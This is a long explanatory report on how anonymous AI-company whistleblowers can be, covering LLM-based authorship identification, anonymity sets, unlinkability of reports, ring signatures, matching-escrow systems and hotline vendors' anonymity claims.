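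Twenty researchers who did the same task were right only 11% of the time. Comparing the model with them overstates its skill, because random guessing among five people would be right 20% of the time. The model did about twice as well as chance. It was less accurate when the candidates worked on closely related problems than when they came from unrelated fields, so a reporter hidden among her own teammates may be slightly harder to identify.

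Models can combine such clues with a web search. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent profiles based on 338 people's posts on the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it offered were right. These people had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who were trying to hide. In a test closer to a whistleblower's report, the agent worked from partly redacted interviews with scientists about their research. It identified 9 of the 33 scientists, as far as Lermen and colleagues could confirm by hand. They argue that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, and that the main change is the cost. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per forum profile.

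Rewriting the text gives partial protection. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a language model build a short profile of a writer's style and then rewrite blog posts and reviews to suppress it. This reduced the score of authorship-recognition software by 60 to 70%. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, have an AI agent try to name a text's author, then use its reasons to decide what to rewrite. Desai and colleagues tested a simple paraphrase against much stronger models. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of 398 private reviews, but lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments only from 17% to 10%.

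A paraphrase that keeps Ruth's meaning also includes the remark from the meeting, so the officers still have twelve people to consider. Asking an AI service to rewrite the report also gives her text to another company, or to Larkfield if she uses a model on Larkfield's systems.

### What a channel can guarantee

These results support an argument that no channel, however well built, can guarantee anonymity, because whether a reporter is anonymous depends on everything the adversary knows. The recipient has to read the report, and may already know who attended which meeting, who objected and how each person writes. The channel's operator controls none of this. Pfitzmann and Hansen cite Claude Shannon's work on secrecy for the principle that no security mechanism can take away knowledge the attacker already has.

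The argument is sound, but it applies to a promise about how anonymous the reporter ends up. An operator can make a narrower promise about how the channel itself changes her anonymity. Pfitzmann and Hansen call this change the "anonymity delta", the difference between a person's anonymity after the attacker has observed the system and her anonymity given only what the attacker knew before. If the difference is zero, the system has preserved whatever anonymity she had.

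Applying this to a hotline requires counting the report's text as part of what the recipient already knows. The officers in Marcus's case then start from 1.92 bits. Suppose the vendor tells them the minute the report arrived, and they learn from Larkfield's network logs that only Marcus and one other person from the meeting were connected to the vendor's site then. The probability that Marcus wrote the report rises to 93%, and the entropy falls to 0.37 bits. The text and the officers' memories had already reduced the entropy by 3.4 bits, and the arrival time, combined with the logs, reduced it by another 1.55. The vendor could have prevented the second reduction by withholding the exact time.

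However, entropy is not a safe way to express the promise. If the logs had cleared Marcus instead, the officers would be left with seven equally likely people. Entropy would rise to 2.81 bits, so anonymity would appear to have improved, even though the real author's probability had risen from 5% to 14%. To avoid this, the operator could make the stricter promise that nothing the channel records or passes on will change the probability of anyone in the set. If the operator can't guarantee that, it could promise a limit on the change, as Richter and Kusner do for what a company can learn from watching a regulator's audits.

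The boundary between channel and content is not always obvious. The user name in the properties of Ruth's PDF arrives with her report, but the vendor could remove it automatically, so a promise about the channel should cover it. The promise should also cover a form that requires her to enter her department or explain how she learned of the problem, because the operator chose those questions, even though she types the answers. Ruth is responsible for the remark she decided to quote, though the form could warn her about it.

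The narrower promise does not protect a person who is the only possible author. In *Terminology for Talking about Privacy by Data Minimization*, a draft that restates the definitions for internet engineers, Hansen and Tschofenig (2011) note that even perfect preservation of anonymity yields none if there was none at the start. An operator who advertises such a channel only as "anonymous" would mislead the reporters in most danger. They need to know before they write that the promise does not cover the content of their reports.

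Its advantage is that an inspector can check it. The inspector can find out whether the vendor stores network addresses, removes file properties and withholds exact arrival times, but not what a compliance officer remembers about a meeting.

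## Unlinkability: whether separate reports can be tied to one another

Suppose Ruth uses the web form again in the spring because Larkfield has shortened another test. Her second report may hide her identity as well as her first did, but she could still be worse off for having sent both if Tom realises that the same person wrote them.

Pfitzmann and Hansen call two items unlinkable if the attacker "cannot sufficiently distinguish" whether they are related. Two reports are related, for this purpose, if the same person wrote both. In their example, two messages are unlinkable when the probability that one person sent both is close to 1 divided by the number of possible senders. If any of twelve people could have written either of Ruth's reports and nothing else connects them, Tom should put the chance of a single author at about one in twelve. If a shared turn of phrase raises that chance to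 nine in ten, he has more or less linked them. As with anonymity, unlinkability depends on the adversary, since the vendor may be able to link reports that Tom cannot.

Linking reports is different from identifying their author. Tom could be certain that one person wrote both reports without knowing who. Pfitzmann and Hansen mention an attacker who uses timing to link all the encrypted messages in a transaction without learning who is behind it. Tom could also know who wrote one report but not the other. If Ruth signs the spring report, her first one stays anonymous only until he links the two. He then knows that she wrote both, along with anything from earlier years that he can link to them.

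### Three reports from a company of 100

Links between reports can also expose a reporter who never signs anything. For example, compliance officers at a smaller AI developer with 100 staff might receive three unsigned reports in a year. Twenty people could have known the facts in the first report, fifteen those in the second and twelve those in the third. The same person wrote all three reports and is in each group. If the officers can't tell that the reports are related, they have at least twelve suspects for each one.

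If they learn that one person wrote all three, they only need to consider people who are in all three sets. Of the 99 employees other than the author, 19 are in the first set, 14 in the second and 11 in the third. If the sets are otherwise independent, the average number of other people who fit all three is:

99 × 19/99 × 14/99 × 11/99 ≈ 0.3

In roughly three cases out of four, the author would be the only person left.

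In practice, the sets overlap more than this because colleagues share projects, meetings and access rights. If all three reports concern one project, the twelve people in the smallest set might all be in the other two. Linking the reports would then leave the same twelve suspects as the third report alone. Linking is most dangerous for someone who reports problems from different parts of the company, since few colleagues will have seen all of them.

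Even without evidence that the reports share an author, the officers could compare the three sets and notice that one name is in all of them. This would be weak evidence, because three sets of these sizes drawn at random from 100 people would share at least one name about 30% of the time. But a manager who already suspects that person may not realize how likely a chance overlap is.

### Pseudonyms

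Ruth's case number is a pseudonym, which Pfitzmann and Hansen define as an identifier other than a person's real name. They distinguish pseudonymity, the use of such an identifier, from anonymity, which concerns whether an attacker can identify someone. A pseudonym may hide its holder well or badly, but either way it links everything the holder does under it.

How much a pseudonym links its holder's actions depends on where she uses it. Pfitzmann and Hansen call a label used for only one transaction a transaction pseudonym. If she uses it exactly once, she is as anonymous as she would be with no label. A nickname or mobile number that she uses everywhere is a person pseudonym, and information about her accumulates under it until it works much like a name. An intermediate option is to use a different label with each communication partner, so that two partners cannot match their records by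 label alone.

Lermen and colleagues conclude from experiments on online accounts that people who post under a lasting username should assume others can link it to their real identity or to their other accounts. Each detail they post makes this more likely. A hotline has far fewer readers than a public forum, but those readers know the possible authors much better.

Even the label can reveal information. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that a sequence number, unlike a random number, may show when it was issued.

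### The inbox

Pfitzmann and Hansen write that complete unlinkability "would prevent any useful two-way communication". A hotline that lets recipients ask questions therefore has to link the messages within a case. Ruth's case number and password do this, and U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes the same arrangement as typical of digital whistleblowing systems. EthicsPoint, a hotline system that NAVEX sells, gives reporters a random "Report Key" that works online and by phone, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

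The password stops other people from writing under Ruth's number. But the inbox also keeps everything she writes in one file, and each answer can shrink her anonymity set. An investigator might reasonably ask about something she would probably never have thought to mention, such as whether she had seen the new schedule before the meeting. If only four of the twelve people at the meeting had seen it, a truthful "yes" cuts the set to four.

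A reporter can refuse to answer investigators' questions, but the University of Michigan's *Report Filing Information* warns that they may then be unable to do a thorough job. The German financial regulator, BaFin, makes the inbox optional. Someone who doesn't use it leaves no lasting label, but BaFin then can't ask her to clarify anything or tell her the result.

Reporters sometimes have to link their reports themselves. If they lose the key or password, EthicsPoint's *Follow Up on a Previously Submitted Concern* tells them to file a new report and say it relates to an earlier one. The recipient then has only the writer's word for the connection, and a colleague who knew about the first report could make the same claim.

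A recipient must be able to follow the conversation, but the operator may not need to know who is collecting the replies. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a new design for SecureDrop, a system through which sources contact journalists. The design hides a source's identity when she fetches messages and does not require her to store anything between visits.

### What connects separate cases

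If Ruth files her spring report as a new case, she gets a new number, so the numbers no longer link the two reports. Other evidence might still link them. She may choose the same unusual password, the vendor may see the same browser settings and home network address, and both reports may arrive late on a Tuesday, a few hours after her team's weekly meeting. The operator can remove much of this evidence, just as it can for a single report.

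The operator has less control over what Ruth writes. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that similar structure, favourite phrases and repeated grammatical mistakes can link messages even if nobody analyses their meaning in depth. Linking two texts by style is in one respect easier than naming their author, because Tom needs only the two reports. Having published nothing therefore doesn't protect Ruth, though two one-page reports give Tom little to compare.

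The topic may be the strongest clue that two reports share an author, but it is unreliable. Two reports about shortened tests suggest one author, but two members of the testing team could have noticed the same practice. If Tom wrongly assumes a single author, he will look for someone who fits both reports and may settle on a person who wrote neither.

### Why recipients want some links

Larkfield's board could reasonably object to making every report unlinkable. It could not tell whether five reports of shortened tests came from five employees or from one employee who wrote five times, and five employees would be much stronger evidence. The reporter may also want a link, to show that she witnessed all of three small incidents that can look trivial one at a time. Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019) observe in *Cryptography for #MeToo* that cases against sexual offenders are most successful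 when they show a repeated pattern.

A privacy guarantee can itself depend on linking reports from the same person. Under the random audits that Richter and Kusner propose, protection weakens with each further report a person files, so the regulator has to set a maximum number of reports per person. It can enforce that maximum only if it has some way to tell which reports come from the same person. For example, to add at most five percentage points to a company's chance of guessing correctly about someone who files up to three reports, the regulator must reduce δ from 0.1 to about 0.033.

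A fresh random number for each case meets several of these needs. The investigator can follow up within the case, and a reporter who wants to show a pattern can cite her earlier numbers. The numbers don't help the board count reporters, because someone who wants to look like five people won't cite earlier ones. To count reporters, the board would need something like linkable signatures, which can show that two messages came from the same unnamed member of a group.

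*Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system based on the EU directive that ties each report's pseudonym to a person entitled to report. The system separates enrolment from reporting, spreads trust across several organisations and allows "controlled identity disclosure". If these organisations can jointly reveal Ruth's name through a controlled procedure, her report is only confidential towards them, though she may be anonymous towards Tom.

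### Reports that stay sealed until they match

Another approach keeps a report unreadable until somebody else reports the same thing. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for victims of sexual assault and harassment. The nonprofit Callisto surveyed more than 200 college survivors, and most said reporting was not worth it unless they knew they were not the only victim.

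The user enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number. Her browser turns this into a long, random-looking value with the help of a server that doesn't learn what she entered. The same identifier always produces the same value. From it the browser derives a line, Y = aX + k, where k is a secret key needed to unlock her report. It then encrypts and submits one point on the line, with X calculated from her account. One point does not determine a line, so nobody can work out k from her report alone. When a second user names the same perpetrator, her browser submits a different point on the same line, and the two points are enough to work out k.

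With small numbers, let a be 3 and k be 7. A user whose X is 2 submits the point (2, 13), and another whose X is 5 submits (5, 22). The line through these points has a slope of 9/3 = 3, so it crosses the vertical axis at 13 − (3 × 2) = 7, which is the key. If the first user reports the same person again, her browser submits (2, 13) again, which reveals nothing new. The system can therefore distinguish two reporters from one who reports twice.

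Only lawyers outside Callisto's staff can read the full reports, and only after a match. Each report includes the name and contact details the user gave, so she is then no longer anonymous to her lawyer, but she has confidentiality backed by legal privilege.

Kuykendall and colleagues found that a dishonest user can pass as a second person and force a match by submitting a random value for X, since the user's own computer supplies it. In their alternative, WhoToo, users register with proof of their real identity. Each accusation carries a signature that shows some registered user made it, and a group of servers can trace the signer only when enough people have accused the same person.

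They illustrate the danger with Bob, who wants to know whether anyone has accused him. If three accusations trigger a match, he can accuse himself twice under false identities and see whether anyone contacts him. A Larkfield manager could probe a matching system for whistleblowers in the same way. Under WhoToo, Bob would have to recruit two registered friends, whose names would be revealed if there was a match. Registration has its own risk. Rajan and colleagues object that, in a similar system, whoever registers the users knows who is likely to be using it. At Larkfield, managers could treat that list as a list of suspects unless it included every employee.

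The nonprofit Psst offers what it calls "information escrow" to tech workers, with a particular focus on AI. TIME reported at Psst's launch in January 2025 that users chose their employer and the subject of their concern from menus. Psst's lawyers looked for matches and put two people in touch only if both agreed. A lawyer held the decryption key, so users had to trust the lawyers even before a match.

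Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a prototype from a Harvard laboratory that would match reports without human involvement. The user's device encrypts the report, splits it into fragments and sends them to independent servers. The servers release their fragments when enough reports concern the same company and subject. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether one person or many have reported. Trapp intends the matching reports to come from different people, but does not explain how the servers would recognise one employee who submits twice.

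Joint disclosures can also make sources harder to identify, because an employer that looks for one person who knew everything disclosed may find nobody. Psst represents a group of former Microsoft employees, and its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately identify who had supplied the information.

Matching works better when a second report is likely and there is time to wait for it. Rajan and colleagues cite an estimate that repeat perpetrators commit 90% of sexual assaults at colleges, so a second report about the same person is reasonably likely. Ruth, by contrast, may be the only one of the twelve who is willing to write, and Larkfield could release its model within weeks. A sealed report would warn nobody in that time. Psst does let users speak to a lawyer without waiting for a match.

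### Does the 2024 letter ask for unlinkability?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls for an anonymous process but does not address whether separate reports can be linked. Its fourth principle, however, seems to assume that messages within a single case can be linked. Saunders illustrates that principle with an employee called Eve, whose company has 30 days to respond to her anonymous report. She hears nothing and goes to a journalist. Eve can know that the company has not responded only if she has somewhere to receive a response, such as an inbox with a case number.

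The letter's three recipients could compare their copies of a concern and see that they had the same report, even if Ruth had a different case number with each. This is mostly useful, because the outsiders can't judge how the board handled a concern unless they know which concern it received. Comparing identical copies also doesn't narrow the set of possible authors, since the same text fits the same people.

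Even if no recipient could identify Ruth alone, they might be able to do so by combining what each of them holds. The board may know who attended the meeting, the regulator's website may have recorded her network address, and the independent organisation may have her answers to six follow-up questions. Separate case numbers and conversations would reduce this risk, as long as the recipients discuss the concern without exchanging her answers or connection data.

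The letter does not limit employees to one report each. In the company of 100, linking three reports on separate concerns would usually narrow the possible authors to one person. The demand for anonymity therefore has to include unlinkability between cases wherever a link could single someone out, unless the author chooses to link her reports. The independent organisation could then announce how many reports it had received about Larkfield but not, without further proof, how many people had written them.

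## Proving that a reporter is an employee without revealing which one

The independent organisation needs proof that the people writing to it work at Larkfield before it can announce how many employees are worried. A regulator deciding whether to demand Larkfield's test records needs the same proof, because anyone who has read the company's published safety documents could write a plausible report that a test was shortened. The board may want to rule out the possibility that a competitor wrote the report before it pays for an investigation.

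The web form doesn't help them because anyone can type into it, and a vendor that deletes Ruth's network address to protect her also deletes a clue to where the report came from. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman describe the same dilemma for a cabinet member who wants to leak a story to a journalist. An ordinary digital signature would identify him, but if he uses a service that strips out everything about the sender, the journalist has no reason to believe that a cabinet member wrote the message.

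Their solution is the ring signature, which proves that someone in a listed group signed a message without revealing which one. It fits the second reading of "verifiably anonymous", in which the recipient can verify the reporter's standing without learning her name.

### A ring of four

Suppose Larkfield has a directory with a public key for every employee. Anyone can use a public key to turn one number into another, but only the holder of the matching private key can reverse the calculation. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key consists of two numbers, e and n. The calculation is y = xᵉ mod n, which raises x to the power e and keeps the remainder after division by n.

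Ruth forms a ring from herself and three teammates, Amir, Bea and Carl. She needs only their public keys, so she doesn't have to ask or tell them.

A simplified version with two-digit numbers shows how Ruth signs. A public formula turns the text of her report into a target, say 62. She has to find one number for each of the four members so that, when she applies each member's public key to that member's number, the results add up to a number ending in 62.

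| Ring member | Number in the signature | Result with the member's public key | How Ruth found the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 35 | 17 | Picked at random |
| Bea | 8 | 80 | Picked at random |
| Carl | 92 | 41 | Picked at random |
| Ruth | 56 | 24 | Worked backwards from 24 with her private key |

The first three results add up to 138, so Ruth needs 24 to reach 162. She can't rely on a random number to give 24, but her private key lets her work backward from 24 to 56.

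Anyone can check the signature by applying the four public keys and adding the results, but they can't see the last column. Amir could have produced the same signature by picking 8, 92 and 56 at random and using his own private key to get from 17 to 35.

Plain addition is too weak for real use. Rivest and colleagues point out that with one common kind of RSA key, a forger could hit the target with nine ring members and no private key at all. Their scheme uses much longer numbers and passes them through a cipher, Eₖ, whose key k comes from the text of the report. Ruth also picks a random starting value, v. For a ring of four, the signature is valid if

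Eₖ(y₄ ⊕ Eₖ(y₃ ⊕ Eₖ(y₂ ⊕ Eₖ(y₁ ⊕ v)))) = v

where y₁ to y₄ are the results in the third column and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The calculation starts at v, takes in one member's result at a time and has to arrive back at v, which is why they call it a ring. Ruth calculates forwards from v to her own place and backwards from v at the other end. The gap between the two gives the result she needs, and her private key turns it into the last number. If anyone later changes a word of the report, k changes and the ring no longer closes.

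### What the signature hides

For any report and starting value, a huge number of sets of four numbers close the ring, and each is equally likely no matter who signs. Rivest and colleagues conclude that even an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot do better than a one-in-four guess. Such an adversary could work out all four private keys and still couldn't identify the signer, so Larkfield would learn nothing about who signed by seizing Ruth's key. Larkfield also couldn't tell from two signatures alone whether the same person had made both.

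A ring signature is only as hard to forge as an ordinary signature from a member of the ring. If Ruth lists all 2,000 employees and one of them has lost a private key, an outsider who finds the key can pass as a Larkfield employee.

The signature also doesn't hide the route the report takes. In Rivest and colleagues' example, the cabinet member sends his signed story through an anonymising service, and Ruth would need to use one too.

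She might later want to prove that she wrote the report, for example if Larkfield dismisses her. Rivest et al. offer a variant in which she generates her colleagues' numbers from a secret seed instead of picking them truly at random. She can then publish the seed to show that she calculated everyone's number but her own. This variant weakens her anonymity, because an adversary with enough computing power could search for the seed and expose her.

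### Group signatures and the manager's key

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced an older method, the group signature, in 1991. A manager sets up the group and gives each member a special key. Signatures by different members look alike to everyone except the manager, who can identify the signer.

This is confidentiality, because someone else can name the reporter. Ruth is anonymous to the regulator that checks her signature, but the manager can name her if he changes his mind or a court orders him to. Rivest and colleagues object that the manager in their example may be under the prime minister's control. Similarly, if Larkfield's HR department managed the keys, it could identify Ruth from her signed reports.

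An outside manager would be safer, and some recipients may prefer one. A manager can trace someone who floods the channel with false reports, which nobody can do with a ring signature. Group signatures can also stay short, whereas a ring signature has to list the whole ring. With typical RSA keys of 2,048 bits, a signature covering all 2,000 Larkfield employees would take about a megabyte, which is tolerable for a report that someone sends once.

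### Counting reporters

Nobody can tell whether two ordinary ring signatures came from the same person, so Ruth could sign five reports and look like five people. A linkable ring signature prevents this by including a tag calculated from the signer's private key. Ruth's five reports would all have the same tag, which would differ from any other employee's. The tag doesn't reveal whose key produced it.

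Linking all of Ruth's reports could expose her, just as linking the three reports at the company of 100 could expose their author. Designers can avoid this by calculating the tag from both her key and a label for the subject, so that her tags match only when her reports are on the same subject. IPTF, which publishes privacy designs on the website of the blockchain Ethereum, describes a petition system in which nobody can similarly link one person's signatures on different petitions. Each signature still proves that the signer is eligible, without an operator checking.

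Anyone with Ruth's private key could recalculate her tag and recognise her reports. If Larkfield created its employees' keys and kept copies, it could do this for all of them. A linkable signature therefore protects anonymity only if employees create their own keys, which ordinary ring signatures don't require.

Few reporters or regulators could judge such a scheme themselves, so even when there is a mathematical proof of anonymity, most people have to rely on specialists who have checked it. Published security arguments can contain mistakes. According to a correction attached to *Unique Ring Signatures*, a paper on a related kind of signature, two other cryptographers found mistakes in its security arguments in 2017. The corrected version proves only a weaker guarantee against forgery.

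### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential works more like a staff card. Larkfield would sign a statement that the holder is an employee and put it on Ruth's device. She could then prove to a regulator that she holds a valid statement without showing it, and Larkfield could not tell which employee's credential she had used.

The credential can also include facts such as a department or an expiry date, and she can choose which to reveal. It doesn't require a list of everyone's public keys, but somebody has to issue it. If Larkfield is the issuer, it could secretly use a different signing key for each employee, so that each proof would identify the person who made it. Employees can guard against this by checking that they all received credentials under the same published key.

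Software companies now sell this idea for staff feedback. zkVerify (2026) describes a credential tied to a login, such as a company account, and says the platform learns only that the credential is valid. The company that runs the login may learn more.

### Proofs from a work email account

The tools closest to practical use rely on email accounts that employees already have, so they don't need a staff directory. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes an app on which people post messages that show their company but not their name. Its developer started the project in September 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *StealthNote*.

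A user signs in with her work Google account, and Google returns a digitally signed token containing her name, email address and company domain. The app has Google include in the token a short value calculated from the text of her message, called a hash. Showing the token would prove that someone at the company wrote the message, but it would also identify her.

Her browser therefore produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that Google signed a token containing this domain and this hash. The token stays on her device, but the app's server and other users can check the proof. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes the same method applied to whistleblowing, with proofs that reveal only the company domain and the hash of the report. *Nozee* presents a similar tool as an improvement on the workplace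 forum Blind, because users never send their work email address to the tool's server.

These tools hide the reporter from readers much better than they hide her from her employer. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, administrators can see which employees use which outside apps, and the log records each authorisation of an app to access account data. Security teams can automate the search with detection.fyi's rule *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application*, which raises an alert when someone in the organisation first signs in to an unfamiliar app, even if the app requests only the user's identity. It directs investigators to the user's email address and network address.

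If Ruth were the first person at Larkfield to use StealthNote, her employer could receive an alert with her name and, a few minutes later, see an anonymous post from a Larkfield employee. Even with a flawless proof, her anonymity set would contain one person. She would be better hidden if hundreds of colleagues had already signed in for ordinary reasons, or if the app let her sign in months before she wrote anything.

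Google might be able to identify her as well. In the design Fischietto describes, the hash is public, and Google has put the same hash into a token for a named account. If Google keeps a record of these hashes, it can look up whose token contained the hash on a given report. Mixing a secret random number into the hash before Google sees it would prevent this, as long as the published proof didn't reveal the mixed value.

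Some other tools use the signature that a company's mail server adds to outgoing email. The employee sends a message from her work account to a private one and builds the proof from the signed message. Larkfield's mail log would show the message, but many people email themselves, so it would be less conspicuous than a login to a whistleblowing app.

Both methods prove that a reporter controls an account, which doesn't guarantee that the reporter is an employee. Contractors may have accounts, and Larkfield could create accounts for fictitious people and use them to discredit the channel with false reports. Former employees usually lose access when they leave, although the 2024 letter asked for a process that they could use too.

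### When an organiser checks the names

Open letters usually rely instead on a person who collects the signatures, decides whether each signatory works at the company, and publishes "Anonymous" in place of some of the names.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies its six unnamed signatories only by company. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that current OpenAI staff had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to an article reprinted in the NZ Herald. No public account explains how anyone confirmed that the six had worked at OpenAI. The organisers were former colleagues and may have known them, but that is a guess.

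The open letters of 2026 had too many signatories to verify through personal acquaintance. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. When the letter had just over 450 signatures, about half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported that the total later reached nearly 900. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) relayed the letter's assurance that signatures "are verified" and that its organisers had no ties to any AI company. That assurance does not specify what evidence the organisers accepted, who saw it or whether they kept it.

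*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development, had more anonymous signatories than the 2024 letter had in total. akrolsmir's copy of the list, saved on 28 July, has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous and show only an employer. There is no documentation of how the organisers checked those 267 people.

The list includes "Roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee. In an exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had thought the pseudonym was "cooler". The organisers therefore had at least one name that they didn't publish, but it is unclear whether they also had names for the 267.

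If they did, those signatories are anonymous to readers, but the organisers know who they are and can only keep that confidential. In another document on petitions, IPTF warns that pressure to disclose falls on whoever checks eligibility, and lists a hostile employer among the threats. An organiser who deletes the evidence after checking it can no longer hand it over, though he may remember some of the names. If he asks signatories to write from their work accounts to prove they are employees, their employer's mail system will also record whom they wrote to.

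A human check still has practical advantages. Without a staff directory, an organiser can accept an old payslip from a former employee, ask a question that only someone on the testing team could answer, and notice when one person tries to sign twice. But readers have to trust the organiser to be honest and careful, whereas anyone can check a ring signature. With a list of their colleagues' public keys, the four people listed as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" could have used linkable ring signatures to prove to every reader that they were four different OpenAI employees.

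### Choosing a plausible ring

A ring signature hides Ruth only among people who could plausibly have written the report. If Bea missed the meeting that Ruth quotes, anyone who knows this can narrow the four possible signers to three. Listing all 2,000 employees in the ring wouldn't help, because the compliance officers would still look at the twelve who attended.

A smaller ring can make the report more convincing. Bender, Katz and Morselli (2005) note in *Ring Signatures* that signers control how much anonymity each signature gives them. If the ring contained only the thirty people who could open the test schedule, the signature would show a regulator that the writer had access to it. A ring of the whole staff would not show this. The compliance officers would learn little from the smaller ring, since the attached schedule already points to the same thirty people. But if Ruth leaves out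 someone who had access, the officers can rule that person out.

Her colleagues also bear some of the risk. Amir, Bea and Carl never agreed to join the ring, and they cannot prove that they didn't sign. A manager who wants to punish somebody may treat all four members as suspects. If the ring includes all staff, suspicion hardly affects anyone the report doesn't already point to.

The necessary keys may not exist. Rivest and colleagues assume that everyone already has a public key in a directory, and Ruth cannot include a colleague who has none. In a forum post, mckiev suggested that an AI company could publish a list of employees linked to their Ethereum wallets, which contain suitable keys. The proof would then depend on the company publishing an honest list, because it could leave people out or add keys that it controls. If the company keeps the directory on its own servers, it may also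 be able to see that Ruth downloaded four keys shortly before a report arrived with a ring of the same four people. Sending the full directory to every employee would remove that clue.

A valid signature would show that the report came from someone with a listed key and that nobody had altered the text since. The regulator would still have to ask Larkfield for the test records to check whether it shortened the test, because an employee can misread a schedule or invent a meeting, and Ruth's signature would be just as valid on a false report.

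## What AI developers and hotline vendors claim about their channels

OpenAI and Anthropic each use a hotline run by an outside vendor, and each describes the hotline's anonymity in a few words. Neither asks staff to prove their employment with a ring signature. OpenAI's hotline appears to run on Integrity Line, a product of the Munich company EQS Group. Anthropic chose NAVEX, which sells EthicsPoint. The vendors also publish their own promises, so an employee who wants to know how safe a hotline is has to read statements from both the developer and the vendor.

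These statements are easy to misread. A company may mean that it will not try to identify the reporter, or that it could not identify her if it tried. The statement may also cover only the company, while the reporter assumes that it covers everyone who handles her report.

### EQS: "cannot be traced by technical means"

EQS Group says on its product page for Integrity Line, *Strengthen your corporate culture through trust and transparency*, that the system ensures a whistleblower's identity "cannot be traced by technical means". The company says this is because its servers store no IP addresses (the network addresses of internet connections), location data, device specifications or any other data that could point to the whistleblower.

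EQS claims anonymity without naming an adversary, so readers will probably assume that the claim holds against everyone. The reason EQS gives supports only anonymity from anyone who searches its servers, such as an EQS employee, a hacker or a court. If Ruth had used Integrity Line on her work laptop, Larkfield could have identified her through the laptop's monitoring software. That software is a technical means, and so is a language model that can name an author from a page of text.

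EQS's servers also hold at least two things that could help identify her: the report itself, with its remark from the meeting of twelve, and the time it arrived. On a newer page, *Give your people a safe way to speak up*, EQS Group says the platform "keeps only the report itself" and no metadata that could lead back to a person. Yet in *AI-powered whistleblowing and case management software*, the company says it timestamps and logs every action in a case, starting with receipt. Compliance teams need some record of when a report arrived, because the EU directive gives them seven days to acknowledge it. But an arrival time can be enough to single someone out when the employer has network logs, as it nearly was for Marcus. EQS does not specify whether compliance officers see the minute or only the day.

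On the newer page, EQS also promises "no metadata collection tied to a reporter's identity". This could mean that EQS collects no metadata that might identify someone, or only that it doesn't store metadata with a reporter's name. EQS could keep a report's exact arrival time under the second meaning but not the first.

None of these promises covers telephone calls in any detail, although EQS offers phone reporting. EQS Group's *List of Subcontractors* includes call centres in Britain, Spain and the United States that customers can choose to use. A caller has no IP address for EQS to store, but her phone number and voice could identify her. EQS also sells an option for taking reports by email, and an ordinary email shows the sender's address.

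### What EQS promises its customers

The contract documents are more precise than the product pages. EQS Group's *Technical and Organizational Measures for EQS Cloud Services* (2024) lists "No logging of IP address data or other metadata of whistle blowers" among the company's safeguards. This commitment covers all whistleblower metadata, whether or not anyone has tied it to an identity, and a customer could complain of a breach of contract if EQS ignored it.

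The document has two exceptions. Companies that EQS has recently acquired may lack some of the listed safeguards, and so may functions that use generative AI, because of limitations at EQS's suppliers. Both exceptions have become more relevant since September 2024, because EQS bought the hotline platform Convercent that December and now advertises AI that transcribes, translates and classifies reports. The exceptions don't show that Convercent or the AI functions log network addresses, but the 2024 document doesn't rule it out.

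AI functions also affect who can read a report. On the older product page, EQS says the customer holds the encryption key and neither EQS nor any third party can access the content. But its list of subcontractors who may come into contact with personal data includes Microsoft, for machine translation and AI services, and Amazon, for AI services. Customers choose whether to use these services. A translation service normally has to process readable text, so the promise that no third party has access can be true for customers who avoid these services, but it is hard to reconcile with their use.

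One customer's notice to reporters matches what EQS promises. NADA Germany, the country's anti-doping agency, takes reports through Integrity Line and tells reporters that the system doesn't store their IP address, that EQS cannot access their data, and that the only cookie contains a session number and expires when they close the browser. This is weak confirmation, since the agency may be repeating what EQS told it.

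EQS also comes closer than NAVEX to the language of the 2024 letter. On the page it last reviewed in May 2026, it offers "True anonymity, not a policy statement" and calls its technical protections "independently verifiable". It doesn't say who can verify them, but it mentions annual audits by the accounting firm PwC.

Ruth would have difficulty checking for herself. EQS Group's *Data Processing Exhibit for EQS Cloud Services* (2026), the company's standard data protection terms, gives the right to audit EQS to the customer, which is the employer Ruth is hiding her identity from. The terms also require EQS to notify the customer promptly if someone asks what data it holds about them, and EQS may not answer without the customer's authorisation. If Ruth asked EQS whether it could identify her, her employer could therefore learn that she had used the hotline.

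### NAVEX: a question about the employer's log

NAVEX's customers publish a standard FAQ on their EthicsPoint sites. One question is whether a report sent from a company computer will appear in a server log of every website the computer has visited, and identify the sender. EthicsPoint answers that it neither creates nor keeps connection logs of its own that contain IP addresses, and concludes that "no information linking your PC to EthicsPoint is available".

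The employee asked about the employer's log, but NAVEX answered about its own. Even if NAVEX keeps no log, its conclusion does not follow, because Larkfield's network staff could have seen Ruth's computer connect to EthicsPoint if she had filed her report from the office.

NAVEX then suggests that anyone who feels "uncomfortable" reporting from a work PC use a computer elsewhere, such as at a friend's house, which would help avoid the employer's log. In *About EthicsPoint*, another customer's version of the list, employees can also scan a QR code and report by phone. However, NAVEX presents this as a matter of comfort, so an employee who believed the first part of the answer would see no need to follow the advice.

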